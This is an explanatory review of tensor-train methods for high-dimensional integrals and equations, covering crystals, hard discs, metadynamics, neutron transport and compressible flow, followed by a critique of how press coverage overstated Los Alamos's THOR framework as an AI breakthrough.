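Both tests are one-dimensional, which suits a tensor train. In *Stochastic Path Compression for Spectral Tensor Networks on Cyclic Graphs*, Grimm and Eaves (2026) needed at least a terabyte of memory to go beyond 3×3 spins on a square lattice with a single train. They therefore placed the cores on a grid and linked those on neighbouring sites.

A grid contains loops, which make the final summation much harder. Peng, Gray and Chan (2022), in *Arithmetic circuit tensor networks, multivariable function representation, and high-dimensional integration*, explain that the number of operations needed to sum a network without loops grows in proportion to the number of tensors. With loops, the number needed for an exact sum generally grows exponentially, so one has to compress the network during the calculation and accept some error. Peng and colleagues built their networks directly from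 the additions and multiplications that define a function, and computed integrals of polynomials and Gaussians in up to 50 dimensions.

Grimm and Eaves control the ranks by choosing random closed paths through the network, favoring high-rank links, and compressing along each path. For large enough lattices, this used 90 percent less memory than compressing each link only when an interaction changes it. They reached 16×16 spins with up to 32 allowed directions each.

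They also treated 32 spins joined in a partly random network, the closest any of these tests comes to disorder. For a 16-spin version, the free energy was within 1 percent of the value from a quasi-Monte Carlo integral with about four billion points, except at the lowest temperature. Each spin still had a fixed set of neighbours, unlike an atom in a liquid.

### Recording which places are occupied

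In *Statistical mechanics in continuous space with tensor network methods*, Park, Begušić and colleagues (2026) studied hard discs that are free to move in a plane. The discs cannot overlap and do not otherwise interact. Metropolis and colleagues simulated the same system in 1953.

The method removes the exchange problem by recording whether each place is occupied, without recording which disc is there. The number of discs can vary, so the quantity to compute is the grand partition function

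Ξ = Σ exp(μN/kT) Z_N / N!

The sum runs over all numbers of discs N, Z_N is the configurational integral for N discs, and the chemical potential μ controls how many discs the system tends to hold. The N! ways of labelling a pattern of occupied places all have the same weight, so no division by N! is needed if each pattern is counted once.

Park and colleagues divide the plane into square cells 7/8 of a disc diameter wide, each with a 6×6 grid of positions. Each cell is either empty or has one disc at one of its 36 points, so it has 37 possible states. At this cell width, a disc can only overlap with discs in the eight surrounding cells, so the network needs only short links. The limit of one disc per cell is slightly too strict, because two discs at opposite corners of a cell's grid would be 1.03 diameters apart and just fit.

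The cells are in the tradition of Lennard-Jones–Devonshire theory, but here discs can occupy any cell, and the network includes interactions between neighbouring cells.

The program sums the network by absorbing the grid one row at a time into a train and compressing the train after each row. In an infinite system, the density converged quickly to the Monte Carlo value at low and moderate densities, but convergence was slow at μ = 10 (in units of kT) and above. Park and colleagues attribute this to the approach to freezing, where a repeating train has to represent a crystal in all its possible positions at once.

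For higher densities, they used a finite box about 19 diameters across, with ranks of up to 500. Near the freezing density, this box would hold roughly 300 discs. At μ = 12, the discs formed a crystal, though the walls prevented the usual hexagonal arrangement. The calculation gives the absolute free energy directly. The rank needed for a given accuracy did not depend on the size of the box, so the computing time grows in proportion to the area.

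Park and colleagues compare this with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a Monte Carlo method that estimates the relative weight of each number of discs. The computation Wang–Landau needed grew roughly exponentially with the area. The two methods gave consistent free energies, and the tensor network's were more precise. They left out thermodynamic integration, which researchers commonly use for free energies, because the computation it needs depends on the reference system. The tests therefore don't show whether the tensor network would outperform it.

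### Keeping the simulation and compressing the bias

Metadynamics helps a simulation cross energy barriers. The user chooses a few collective variables, such as the angles of rotation about a molecule's bonds. At regular intervals, the program adds a small hill of energy at the current values of these variables, which pushes the molecule away from states it has already visited. The hills add up to a bias, whose shape eventually gives the free energy as a function of the variables.

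Storing the bias on a grid takes too much memory when there are many variables. Strand, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive tensor train metadynamics for high-dimensional free energy exploration*, could not store such a grid for six or more variables on a computer with 375 gigabytes of memory. A list of all the hills takes less memory, but each simulation step becomes slower as the list grows. Strand and colleagues instead compress the hills into a tensor train every few million steps.

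Each hill is a product of one-variable Gaussians, so it has rank one, and the sum of the hills is known exactly. The program multiplies this sum by small random tensors to get compact summaries called sketches, then finds each core by solving a small set of linear equations. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of variables times the number of hills. Strand and colleagues chose sketching over TT-cross because TT-cross often needs repeated passes to find good pivots, which makes the amount of computation hard to control.

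They tested the method on four peptides in a vacuum, with 2 to 14 angles as variables, and checked the results against simulations that exchange copies of the molecule between temperatures. With two angles, the tensor train had no clear advantage over ordinary metadynamics. With six and eight angles, it became more accurate after about 150 nanoseconds of simulation. In the 14-angle run, on a peptide of nine units, the train's highest rank at the end was only 16.

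The tensor train also needed smoothing. In a test with eight angles and no smoothing, most of the free-energy curves drifted away from the reference after 200 nanoseconds. Too much smoothing, however, delayed the crossing of a high barrier. Small compression errors matter less here than in a direct integral, because later hills fill in places where the bias is too low.

### What a dense three-dimensional liquid would require

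The methods differ in what they compress, so their largest tests are not directly comparable:

| Work | What it compresses | How it builds the network | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Pair correlations | Singular value decomposition and sampling, then repeated algebra | 3D uniform and confined fluids, no fixed number of atoms |
| Grimm and colleagues | Boltzmann factor | Algebra, one interaction at a time | 1D, 20 classical spins |
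| Grimm and Eaves | Boltzmann factor | The same algebra on a network with loops | 2D, 256 spins |
| Park and colleagues | Boltzmann factor of occupied cells | Directly from the pair interactions | 2D, a box for roughly 300 discs, and an infinite system |
| Strand and colleagues | Bias added to a simulation | Random sketches | One peptide in 3D, 14 angles |

Park and colleagues have come closest to computing the full integral for a liquid, but extending their method to three dimensions would be a large step. A cubic cell with six grid points along each edge has 216 positions, so it would have 217 states, counting the empty one, instead of the 37 in two dimensions. But at the same grid spacing, up to four hard spheres would fit in one cell, at alternate corners. The program would then need many more states per cell, or smaller cells with interactions that reach further. The summation would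 also have to absorb a whole layer at a time, and each layer is itself a grid with loops.

Real atoms also attract each other over several diameters, and potentials for metals are not sums over pairs of atoms. Park and colleagues are working on longer-range potentials and say that existing three-dimensional tensor networks for lattice models could be a starting point.

Integral decimation is further from computing such integrals for liquids because its published tests have no moving particles. In principle, one could apply it to Park and colleagues' cells, since their energy is a sum of pair terms and each cell has 37 states, close to the 32 directions per spin that Grimm and Eaves handled, but the difficulties of three dimensions would remain.

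Johnson and colleagues already treat three-dimensional liquids, but the approximate theory they use introduces more error than the compression does. TT-metadynamics works with realistic molecules in three dimensions, and it could be useful in a liquid if a few dozen variables or fewer describe the process. However, it gives only free-energy differences along those variables, and it still needs molecular dynamics to move every atom.

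## What research at Los Alamos did THOR grow out of?

THOR grew out of research on finding patterns in large datasets. By 2020, a Los Alamos group that included Boian Alexandrov was compressing stored arrays of data into tensor trains. By 2023, he and his colleagues were computing integrals and solving differential equations by using the same format for arrays far too large to store. The crystal calculation is part of this later work, and Los Alamos National Laboratory presents THOR as a framework for both integrals and partial differential equations.

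### Patterns in stored data

Large simulations produce arrays with many indices, such as position, time and the quantity recorded. A few hidden processes, such as an explosion or an earthquake, may account for most of the data. In *Distributed Non-Negative Tensor Train Decomposition* (2020), Bhattarai, Vangara and colleagues compressed such arrays in a form meant to keep these processes recognisable.

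Densities, populations and probabilities are never negative, so their method allows no negative numbers in the cores either. The patterns in the cores can then only add up. An ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) can produce a small density by subtracting one large pattern from another, and neither pattern need mean anything by itself. The method works as follows:

1. Arrange the array as a matrix, with the first index as rows and all the others as columns.
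2. Use an SVD to choose the rank. It is the smallest one at which the discarded singular values fall below a set fraction of the total.
3. Approximate the matrix as a product of two matrices without negative entries. The left one is the first core.
4. Reshape the right one so that the second index joins the rows, and repeat.

This procedure is nearly the same as Oseledets's construction by SVD, and it also starts from the complete array. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore split the array among many processors and tested the program on 16 to 256 of them.

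Real data did not compress well at high accuracy. One test used photographs of 38 people under 64 lighting conditions, or about 4.9 million numbers. A rank-one train needs only 192 numbers, about 25,500 times fewer, but its error was 55 percent. Reducing the error to 4 percent took a train almost as large as the data. An ordinary train, which allows negative numbers, had an error of 1.3 percent at a similar size. The non-negative train was slightly better at removing noise added to a photograph. Its best reconstruction scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary train.

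The largest test used a 500-gigabyte array, which the program compressed by a factor of about 160,000 with an error of three parts in a million. Bhattarai and colleagues made the array by multiplying random cores with ranks of 20, 30 and 40, so a compact tensor train was certain to exist. The test shows that the program can handle an array of that size, but not that real datasets that large have low rank.

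### From data to functions

A photograph exists before it is compressed, so a program can read all of its pixels and compare the result with the original, but it cannot obtain more detail than the camera recorded. Some of what the camera recorded is noise, so a perfect reproduction is not desirable.

The Boltzmann factor of a crystal is different because a formula defines it. A program can evaluate it at any point on any grid, without measurement noise, but can visit only a tiny fraction of the grid. TT-cross builds a tensor train from those values, but nobody can check the train against the whole array.

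The cores also serve different purposes. Data analysts interpret the patterns in them, while THOR uses them only to compute an integral. The Boltzmann factor is never negative, but THOR's rank-two approximation of it can fall below zero at some grid points because the inverse matrices between the cores have negative entries. This would be unacceptable to a data analyst looking for probabilities, but it does not harm the integral if the errors are small or cancel.

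The crystal work grew most directly out of a 2023 paper on multidimensional integration by Alexandrov, Gianmarco Manzini, Erik Skau, Duc Truong and Radoslav Vuchkov. Skau had worked on the 2020 data paper, and Truong was later the lead author of the crystal paper. Truong and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for their example of an intractable 100-dimensional grid and, along with earlier work from outside Los Alamos, for the use of tensor trains in high-dimensional integrals. Dolgov and Savostyanov had already integrated in more than a thousand dimensions, so the general idea did not originate at the laboratory. The new part of the crystal work was choosing pivots from the lattice.

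### Neutrons in a cube of plutonium

The internal research project that supported the crystal paper (20230067DR) also funded differential equation solvers. These were developed alongside the crystal method, which does not use them.

The most striking results concern neutrons. Truong, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Networks for Solving Realistic Time-independent Boltzmann Neutron Transport Equation*, calculated whether a block of plutonium can sustain a chain reaction. The unknown is the neutron flux Ψ, which depends on position, direction of travel and energy. On a grid, the equation becomes

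HΨ = SΨ + (1/k_eff) FΨ

The left side describes neutrons moving away or colliding. On the right, S describes neutrons that scatter into a given direction and energy, and F describes those that fission releases. Dividing the fission term by k_eff would make the reaction exactly steady. The system is critical when k_eff is 1. The number of neutrons grows if k_eff is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

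The standard method is to iterate:

1. Guess a flux and a value of k_eff.
2. Compute the scattering and fission terms from that flux.
3. Solve for the flux that balances them.
4. Multiply k_eff by the ratio of the new total fission to the old, and repeat until it settles.

The largest grid had 512 points along each of three axes, 128 directions, and 256 energy groups, or 4.4 trillion unknowns in total. Storing Ψ alone in double precision would take about 35 terabytes.

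H has a simple structure that makes it easy to compress. The part that describes motion along x takes a difference between neighbouring points in x, averages neighbouring points in y and z, multiplies by the x component of the direction, and leaves the energy unchanged. Each operation involves one index and is a small matrix, so the whole part is a rank-one product of five matrices. The boundary conditions depend on the signs of the three direction components, which gives eight cases. With three parts for motion and one for collisions, H is a sum of 32 such products. The researchers can write down the cores from the equation without searching for pivots.

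They then split every index into binary digits, as in the quantized tensor trains used for liquids. This gives 42 digits: nine for each spatial axis, seven for direction and eight for energy. To find Ψ in step 3, the program rewrites the linear system as a minimisation problem. It solves a small problem for one core at a time, holding the others fixed, and never expands Ψ into the full array.

One test of the method used a one-dimensional plutonium slab that is exactly critical, so its true k_eff is 1. The computed k_eff approached 1 as the number of directions increased. The tensor-train value differed by about 10⁻⁷ from the value the same iteration gave with full matrices.

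### A speed-up of 7,500 times

The main test used a cube version of Jezebel, a nearly spherical plutonium assembly that researchers used in 1954 and 1955 to measure a critical mass. The test checked the tensor-train program, which ran on a ten-core desktop computer, against PARTISN, the laboratory's own transport program, which ran on a cluster.

| Points per axis | k_eff from PARTISN | PARTISN (core hours) | Tensor train (core hours) | Ratio | Error in k_eff |
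|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0275823 | 22.6 | 0.10 | 217 | 6.5×10⁻⁵ |
| 256 | 1.0276025 | 214 | 0.16 | 1,349 | 3.3×10⁻⁵ |
| 512 | 1.0276074 | 1,940 | 0.26 | 7,564 | 3.4×10⁻⁵ |

On the largest grid, the desktop took 92 seconds and PARTISN took 6,062 seconds on 1,152 cores. The desktop therefore finished about 66 times faster, and the abstract's figure of more than 7,500 also accounts for the number of cores. The discrepancy is below 10⁻⁵ according to the abstract, but the errors in the results are 3 to 7 × 10⁻⁵.

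The ratio grows with the grid because PARTISN's work increases roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns, while the tensor train's hardly increases. But a finer grid is worth using only if it improves the answer, and PARTISN's k_eff changed by just 2.5×10⁻⁵ between the coarsest and finest grids, less than the tensor train's error on the finest one. For k_eff alone, PARTISN on the coarsest grid was therefore closer to the fine-grid value than the tensor train was on the finest. That PARTISN run took 22.6 core hours, 88 times the tensor train's 0.26.

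The benchmark's use of 256 energy groups also raises the ratio. Los Alamos traditionally uses 30, because the amount of computation is proportional to the number of groups. With 30, PARTISN would need about 8.5 times less computation. The ratio would then fall from 88 to about 10 if the tensor-train calculation took as long as before, though it might well become faster too. As with tin, the speed-up depends heavily on how much work the reference calculation does.

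The claim of "yottabyte compression" also needs care, because it is based on storing every entry of H, and almost all of them are zero. Stored in full, H would take about 130 yottabytes (1.3×10²⁶ bytes), while its tensor train takes about 0.4 megabytes. Each row has at most eight nonzero entries, and storing only those for the whole matrix would take about 280 terabytes. PARTISN doesn't store even those, because it computes the effect of H as it runs.

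The compression of the flux is a more useful measure. The tensor train for the flux, Ψ, takes 1.15 megabytes instead of 35 terabytes. PARTISN can keep only the sum over directions, which takes 275 gigabytes. Truong, Ortega and colleagues suggest that with the complete flux and all the operators in memory, other methods could find several solutions of the equation at once.

They also calculated how fast the number of neutrons would grow. On the largest grid, this took 337 seconds, compared with 12,784 seconds for PARTISN, and used about 4,400 times fewer core-seconds.

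The cube is a favourable case because it is a single uniform alloy, so the probability of a collision does not depend on position. A reactor core has fuel, coolant and structural parts in a detailed pattern, so the collision and fission terms would need more products, and the flux would probably have higher ranks.

### Treating time as another dimension

*Tensor Network Space-Time Spectral Collocation Method for Time Dependent Convection-Diffusion-Reaction Equations* (Adak, Truong and colleagues, 2024) solves equations that describe how a substance drifts, spreads and reacts. It represents the solution with high-degree polynomials in both space and time, and solves for all times together. If the solution is smooth, the error falls exponentially as the degree rises. Most programs instead advance one time step at a time, and in a simple scheme the error falls only in proportion to the length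 of the step.

The drawback is the size of the linear system. With 32 points in time and along each spatial axis, there are about a million unknowns, and the full matrix would take about 9 terabytes. Adak and colleagues report that, compared with the same method on a full grid, tensor trains reduce such matrices from terabytes to kilobytes and make the calculation tens of thousands of times faster. A conventional program that steps through time would be a stronger baseline, because it never forms the large matrix.

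### Shocks in a gas

Gas flow is a harder test of low rank because shock waves create sharp edges. In *Tensor-Train WENO Scheme for Compressible Flows*, Danis, Truong and colleagues (2024) stored the density, momentum and energy of a gas as tensor trains with one core for each spatial axis. Because there are only three axes, most of the saving comes from their length. A full grid with n points per axis has n³ values, while a train has a number proportional to n if its ranks stay fixed.

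WENO is a standard scheme for computing flows with shocks. It combines several estimates of the flow between grid points and gives little weight to any estimate that crosses a shock. Computing the weights requires division, which has no direct formula in the tensor-train format. Danis and colleagues therefore use TT-cross, as the crystal method does. TT-cross calls an ordinary routine that computes the scheme at one point, and builds the train from the results at selected points. They run it repeatedly in every time step, with the current flow as the starting guess.

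After each update, the program rounds the trains to a lower rank. Rounding too coarsely loses the scheme's accuracy, but if the tolerance is too tight, the ranks can grow and slow the calculation. Danis and colleagues tie the tolerance to the grid spacing so that the rounding error shrinks as fast as the scheme's own error. In smooth test problems, this preserved WENO's fifth-order accuracy, meaning that halving the grid spacing cuts the error by a factor of about 32.

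The speed-up depends on the flow:

- **A smooth vortex.** On a grid of 320×320×320 points, the tensor train was 102 times faster. On 40×40×40, it took about as long as the full-grid program. The vortex does not vary along the third axis, so one of the two ranks is always one.
- **A smooth wave that varies along all three axes.** The speed-up was 35 with the tolerance that kept fifth-order accuracy throughout, and almost 65 with a looser one.
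- **A shock tube.** The speed-up exceeded 1,000, which is the figure in the abstract. This flow varies along one axis only and has rank one. The full-grid program ran only up to 160 points per axis, and Danis and colleagues extrapolated its time to 640. An ordinary one-dimensional program would solve the same problem with 640 points in total.

Danis and colleagues report no speed-up for their two hardest flows, a shock that hits a wall at an angle and the mixing of two fluids of different density. The slanted shock resembles the problem of two atoms that share the same space in a liquid, because the position of its edge along one axis depends on the position along the other. Its starting state has a rank of about 0.58 times the number of vertical grid points, or 139 on the finer grid of 960×240×240. A tensor train of that rank holds about 167,000 numbers. This is only a slight compression,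 because the starting state does not vary along the third axis and would fit in a plain two-dimensional table of 230,400 numbers. The ranks rise further as the shock reflects.

TT-cross failed to build this starting state, so the researchers built it by summing one rank-one train for each horizontal row of the grid. As with the crystal, they knew where the sharp feature was, so they could avoid a blind search.

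### Where the cores come from

All these methods replace a large array with a chain of cores, but they obtain the cores in different ways:

| Work | What the train represents | How the program gets the cores |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Stored data | Factorises the complete array |
| Truong, Ortega and colleagues | Terms of the neutron equation | Builds them from known small matrices |
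| Truong, Ortega and colleagues | Neutron flux | Solves for one core at a time |
| Danis and colleagues | Changing state of a gas | Applies TT-cross in every time step |
| Truong and colleagues | Boltzmann factor of a crystal | Evaluates fibres through known pivots |

The crystal has by far the most dimensions. A cell of 256 atoms has 768 coordinates, while gas flow has three dimensions and the neutron flux has five indices before the split into digits. But at rank one the crystal calculation is much simpler, with no equation to solve and no time steps. Success with neutrons or gases is therefore weak evidence about crystals, and vice versa, because each application depends on whether its own arrays have low rank.

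### The code and the funding

Both generations of this research received money from the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, the laboratory's internal research fund. Project 20190020DR paid for the work on data, and project 20230067DR supported the crystal, neutron and gas-flow papers.

The THOR Project is available on GitHub, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory press release. It is easy to confuse with NCSU-NCSG's *THOR*, another program on GitHub that also deals with radiation transport but works on irregular meshes. The research papers relied partly on older public software. The neutron and gas-flow solvers use Ivan Oseledets's MATLAB library, *oseledets/TT-Toolbox*, which includes routines for linear systems, eigenvalue problems and cross approximation. The 2020 data program is written in Python. Alexandrov and Petsev took the maximum-volume routine for their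 alloy calculations from the Python package teneva.

Anyone could repeat the copper calculation without a tensor library, using the published potential and two free programs, LAMMPS and the Atomic Simulation Environment.

Argon would be harder to reproduce because one would need the distance between the two pivots and either the trained neural network or the quantum-chemical data to train a similar one. The rank-one formula is as simple for tin as for copper, but reproducing tin's published phase boundary exactly would also require the starting structures from the preparatory simulations.

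## Is THOR artificial intelligence, and did it solve a century-old problem?

THOR is artificial intelligence only in a loose sense, and it has not solved the configurational integral in general. It computes the integral with numerical linear algebra, and machine learning is used only in the potential for argon. Truong and colleagues computed an approximation of the integral for perfect crystals of one element. The "AI" label and the description of the challenge as "100-year-old" come from the press releases, but the phrase "first principles" appears in both the press releases and the paper.

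### From preprint to headline

The work reached the public in stages:

- 27 May 2025: Truong and colleagues post the preprint. A revised version carries the date 26 July.
- 27 August 2025: *Physical Review Materials* publishes the paper as article 083802 of volume 9.
- 15 September 2025: Los Alamos National Laboratory issues its press release.
- 16 September 2025: The University of New Mexico issues its own version, with added remarks by Dimiter Petsev, a co-author who works there.
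- 12 October 2025: SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025) repeats the university's text in slightly different words.
- 15 March 2026: ScienceDaily's *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds* (2026) starts a second wave of coverage.

Truong and colleagues don't use the name THOR or call their method AI in the preprint or the journal's abstract. The laboratory added both in its release. The preprint also used the word "novel", which was dropped from the journal's abstract and restored by the laboratory.

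Each headline was bolder than the last. The laboratory wrote that an "AI tensor network-based computational framework" had cracked a "physics challenge". SciTechDaily left out the tensor networks and wrote of an "AI Breakthrough". ScienceDaily wrote that THOR AI "solves" a "problem" "in seconds".

The account of how the work began also changed. According to the university, Alexandrov described his team's methods to Petsev, who thought of applying them to the configurational integral "as a test problem". In SciTechDaily's version, Petsev realised that they could solve the integral directly, "a task previously regarded as impossible".

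Six months after the release, ScienceDaily described the framework as new, and a blog that copies its feed carried the summary the same day. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog ran the story twice, first under Los Alamos National Laboratory's headline and then as *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds*. The Iranian news site ANA repeated SciTechDaily's text under the headline *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem*, and a Turkish site reposted a story from the American site Interesting Engineering.

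No major newspaper or news agency appears to have covered the work, and no scientist outside the team appears to have commented on it publicly. Nearly all of the many articles about it go back to one release, so they are not independent confirmation. The only outside reaction on SciTechDaily's page is nine reader comments. One reader points out that the method is specific to configurational integrals and is "Not a general purpose tool." The journal's peer review is the only known assessment by other specialists.

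### Does the method learn anything?

"AI" today usually means machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's parameters until the model fits a set of examples, then applies the model to cases it hasn't seen. The rank-one calculation for copper instead puts about 20 computed energies into a fixed formula. It fits no parameters, and nothing from it helps with the calculation for argon.

The laboratory says it integrated the framework with machine-learning potentials, but in the paper only the argon potential is a neural network. The potentials for copper and tin are formulas. The best-known figure, a speed-up of more than 400, is for tin, so that calculation involved no machine learning. For argon, the molecular dynamics simulations THOR was compared with used the same neural network, so using it does not make THOR any more of an AI method than they are.

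The case for the AI label is stronger for the general TT-cross algorithm. It evaluates some entries of a tensor, uses the results to choose which entries to evaluate next, and builds a model that predicts the rest. This is close to active learning. Specialists also use the word "learning", and Núñez Fernández and colleagues put it in the title of their paper on the subject, although they explain the reduction in computation in terms of low-rank matrices and standard linear algebra.

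However, the 2025 crystal method skips TT-cross's search for pivots, because Truong and colleagues take the pivot from the known crystal structure. TT-SCHA, the 2026 method for alloys, does search for pivots, so the label "artificial intelligence" fits it slightly better than it fits the 2025 method, which made the headlines.

The AI label also reflects where the work came from. Alexandrov's group had earlier used tensor trains to find hidden patterns in data without labelled examples, a standard kind of machine learning. His title in the release is "senior AI scientist", and the preprint's general reference on tensor networks is a review from the journal *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning*.

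Los Alamos National Laboratory had already attributed its neutron transport result to "artificial intelligence methods" in *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (21 May 2024). That solver has no training data either, since it starts from a known equation. The laboratory evidently counts tensor networks as AI whatever they compute. Its website now files the THOR release under "Super Intelligence", which is probably its general name for the field, since the site's list of topics has no separate heading for AI.

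Other groups describe the same mathematics differently. Grimm and colleagues call their tensor-train integration "quantum-inspired", after the physics in which such networks first became common. Simons Foundation's *The Mathematical Tools Trailblazing the Quantum Future* (2026) presents tensor networks as mathematical tools. In Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026), a researcher named Tindall likens them to "a zip file for the wave function". Compression is the most informative description for THOR, because whether the method works depends on how well the Boltzmann factor compresses.

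Calling THOR "AI" can mislead readers about more than its technique. Inside Telecom's *AI Cracks Code that Stumped Physicists for 100 Years* uses THOR to question whether science still needs human understanding, and claims that its algorithms can uncover physical laws that people never derived. THOR starts from Gibbs's integral and a potential that the user supplies, and it derives no laws. People can also understand how it works, since the rank-one formula fits on one line and each factor in it is the width of an energy valley.

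### Which problem is a century old?

The configurational integral is more than a century old. Josiah Willard Gibbs set out the statistical mechanics behind it in a 1902 book. When Truong and colleagues write "over a century" at the start of their paper, they are referring to the broader effort to explain the properties of matter from the motion of its atoms. The difficulty with the integral is evaluating it accurately for a particular material. Unlike an unproved conjecture, this problem has no single precise statement or agreed test for a solution, so whether anyone has solved it depends on what one requires of a solution.

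Researchers could compute the value of Z for a realistic model of a crystal long before THOR. Frenkel and Ladd published their method for computing absolute free energies in 1984, and a free energy gives Z directly. Alexandrov and Petsev cite that work in 2026, along with papers on self-consistent springs from 1955 and 1970. The tin test itself depended on an existing solution, because the phase boundary THOR had to match came from free energies that calphy computed for both forms by thermodynamic integration.

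Calculating configurational integrals without sampling isn't new either. Lennard-Jones and Devonshire's cell theory did this approximately in 1937. The 2019 paper *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics* used what amounts to the rank-one formula for cubic crystals and, as its title shows, also announced a solution. Truong and colleagues added a derivation from tensor trains, which makes the rank-one formula the first in a series of increasing rank.

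In the strictest sense, solving the problem would mean evaluating the integral accurately for any material, and THOR is far from doing that. Truong and colleagues restrict their claims to crystals of identical atoms, and by 2026 Alexandrov and Petsev had found that the same method gave unreliable pressures for an ordered alloy. Liquids and glasses are even harder to handle than alloys.

Petsev says in the university's version of the release that people considered a direct solution impossible because the integral often has thousands of dimensions. It is impossible on a full grid, but the number of dimensions is a poor measure of what THOR achieved. At rank one, a cubic crystal of a million atoms needs the same single sum as one of 256 atoms, and the formula leaves out the coupling between dimensions, which is the hard part of the problem.

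Truong says in the release that the work replaces "century-old simulations and approximations". No computer simulation is that old. The Monte Carlo method of Metropolis and colleagues dates from 1953, 72 years before the release. Some of the approximations are old enough, such as Einstein's model of 1907, but the rank-one formula relies on the same assumption that every atom vibrates independently.

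### Two meanings of "first principles"

Truong ends the sentence by calling the new method "a first-principles calculation". Truong and colleagues also write in the preprint's conclusion that their approach evaluates configurational integrals "from first principles", so the claim did not originate in the press office.

To most people who simulate materials, "first-principles" describes where the forces between atoms come from. Shaw (2026), in *Highly accurate first-principles models of molecular interactions*, defines first-principles models as interaction potentials derived only from quantum-mechanical data. The argon potential fits this definition because Truong and colleagues trained it only on quantum-mechanical calculations. The copper potential does not, because its developers fitted the constants in its formula to measured properties of metals. Both potentials are inputs to THOR, and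 a simulation that used the same potential would fit the same description.

A potential derived entirely from quantum mechanics can still be wrong if the calculations behind it leave something out. Shaw found that an explicit term for many-body dispersion, the part of the van der Waals attraction that isn't a sum over pairs of atoms, was critical for predicting the properties of organic liquids. The calculations behind THOR's argon network have the same kind of omission, since they leave out the three-atom part of that attraction, though the size of the effect may differ in compressed argon.

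Shaw's models also reproduce measured differences between light and heavy water, which arise from the quantum behaviour of the nuclei. THOR couldn't reproduce such differences with any potential, because atomic mass does not appear in the classical Z. Two isotopes of an element therefore get the same pressure at a given volume and the same phase boundaries.

Truong and colleagues may instead mean that they start from the definition of Z and integrate, rather than averaging over a simulation. That is a fair description of their starting point. But Monte Carlo starts from the same Boltzmann factor, and its average approaches the exact value of Gibbs's integral as the run gets longer, while the rank-one formula does not converge to that value.

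### "Without loss of accuracy"

The researchers are more careful about accuracy in the paper than the laboratory is in the release. They describe good agreement with particular simulations, but do not give the error figures needed to support the release's phrase "without loss of accuracy". Alexandrov and Petsev later measured the method's error in pressure for nickel–aluminium at 6 to 7 percent.

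In the university's version, Petsev goes further and calls tensor networks "a new standard of accuracy and efficiency" for benchmarking other approaches. The 2025 paper instead benchmarked tensor networks against molecular dynamics. His remark became more accurate a year later, when a disagreement with TT-SCHA led Alexandrov and Petsev to find the two sampling faults in their nickel–aluminium simulations.

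### Errors that retelling added

Later articles introduced mistakes that are in neither the paper nor the releases, and two of them attributed quotations to the wrong researcher. Intelligibberish's *THOR AI Solves 100-Year-Old Physics Problem 400x Faster* credits Alexandrov with Petsev's remark that classical integration would take longer than the age of the universe. Machine Herald's *Los Alamos THOR Framework Uses Tensor Networks* credits Alexandrov with Truong's sentence about century-old simulations. It cites a University of New Mexico report for this, but the university's text names Truong. The Machine Herald byline lists the author as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model, and the page is labeled "Verified pipeline".

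The worst inventions concern accuracy and hardware. In *AI Physics Framework Shatters Century-Old Statistical Barrier*, ZORO, who writes for a site that promotes professional certifications, claims that THOR keeps its errors "below chemical accuracy". Truong and colleagues give no such bound. Chemists usually take chemical accuracy to be 1 kilocalorie per mole, or about 43 meV per atom. An error of that size in the free-energy difference between the two forms of tin would shift the transition temperature by roughly 430 K, which is more than the transition temperature itself, so even if the bound were true, it would be nearly useless for predicting the transition.

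ZORO also describes the results as exact and gives a running time of seconds on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The paper gives computing times only for tin, in core hours, and mentions no graphics processor. Another passage describes the choice of tensor entries as "active learning sampling". Truong and colleagues used active learning only to collect training data for the argon network.

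Some writers connected THOR to unrelated subjects. The blog post *AI Tensor Network Framework Solves 100-Year Physics Challenge in Materials Science* (2025) recommends the method for probing quantum effects, though the integral is classical. Inside Telecom describes molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo as "physics-informed machine learning techniques", which labels the conventional methods as AI too. Aivancity's blog says, attributing the figure to *Nature*, that more than 30 percent of discoveries in computational physics now combine simulation with machine learning. Nothing in the paper or the releases relates to that figure.

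Other errors came from loose phrases in the release. The laboratory wrote that THOR computes "the configurational integral" in seconds rather than thousands of hours. Machine Herald applied this claim to all three sets of calculations, although the tin boundary alone took about five core hours. The same article calls extending THOR to non-crystalline materials "a priority for future work". Truong and colleagues write only that they are optimistic about extending the method, and do not say to what.

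Intelligibberish ends by predicting that the technique is "likely to generalize well" because it works for copper, argon and tin. Each is a crystal of a single element, so success with them is little evidence that it works for anything else, and nickel–aluminium soon provided a counterexample.

Retellings of the release occasionally added useful details. The Interesting Engineering story, which survives in Bizsiziz's *US lab solves 100-year-old physics puzzle by cracking curse of dimensionality*, gives computing times for tin that are missing from the release, 5.8 core hours against 2,560. The preprint gives "about 5" instead of 5.8. Using 5.8 makes the ratio 441, which matches the claim of "more than 400 times" more closely than the preprint's figures do. The more precise number may come from the journal version of the paper, but the same article also says the new calculation takes "seconds"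 in one paragraph and "hours" in another.
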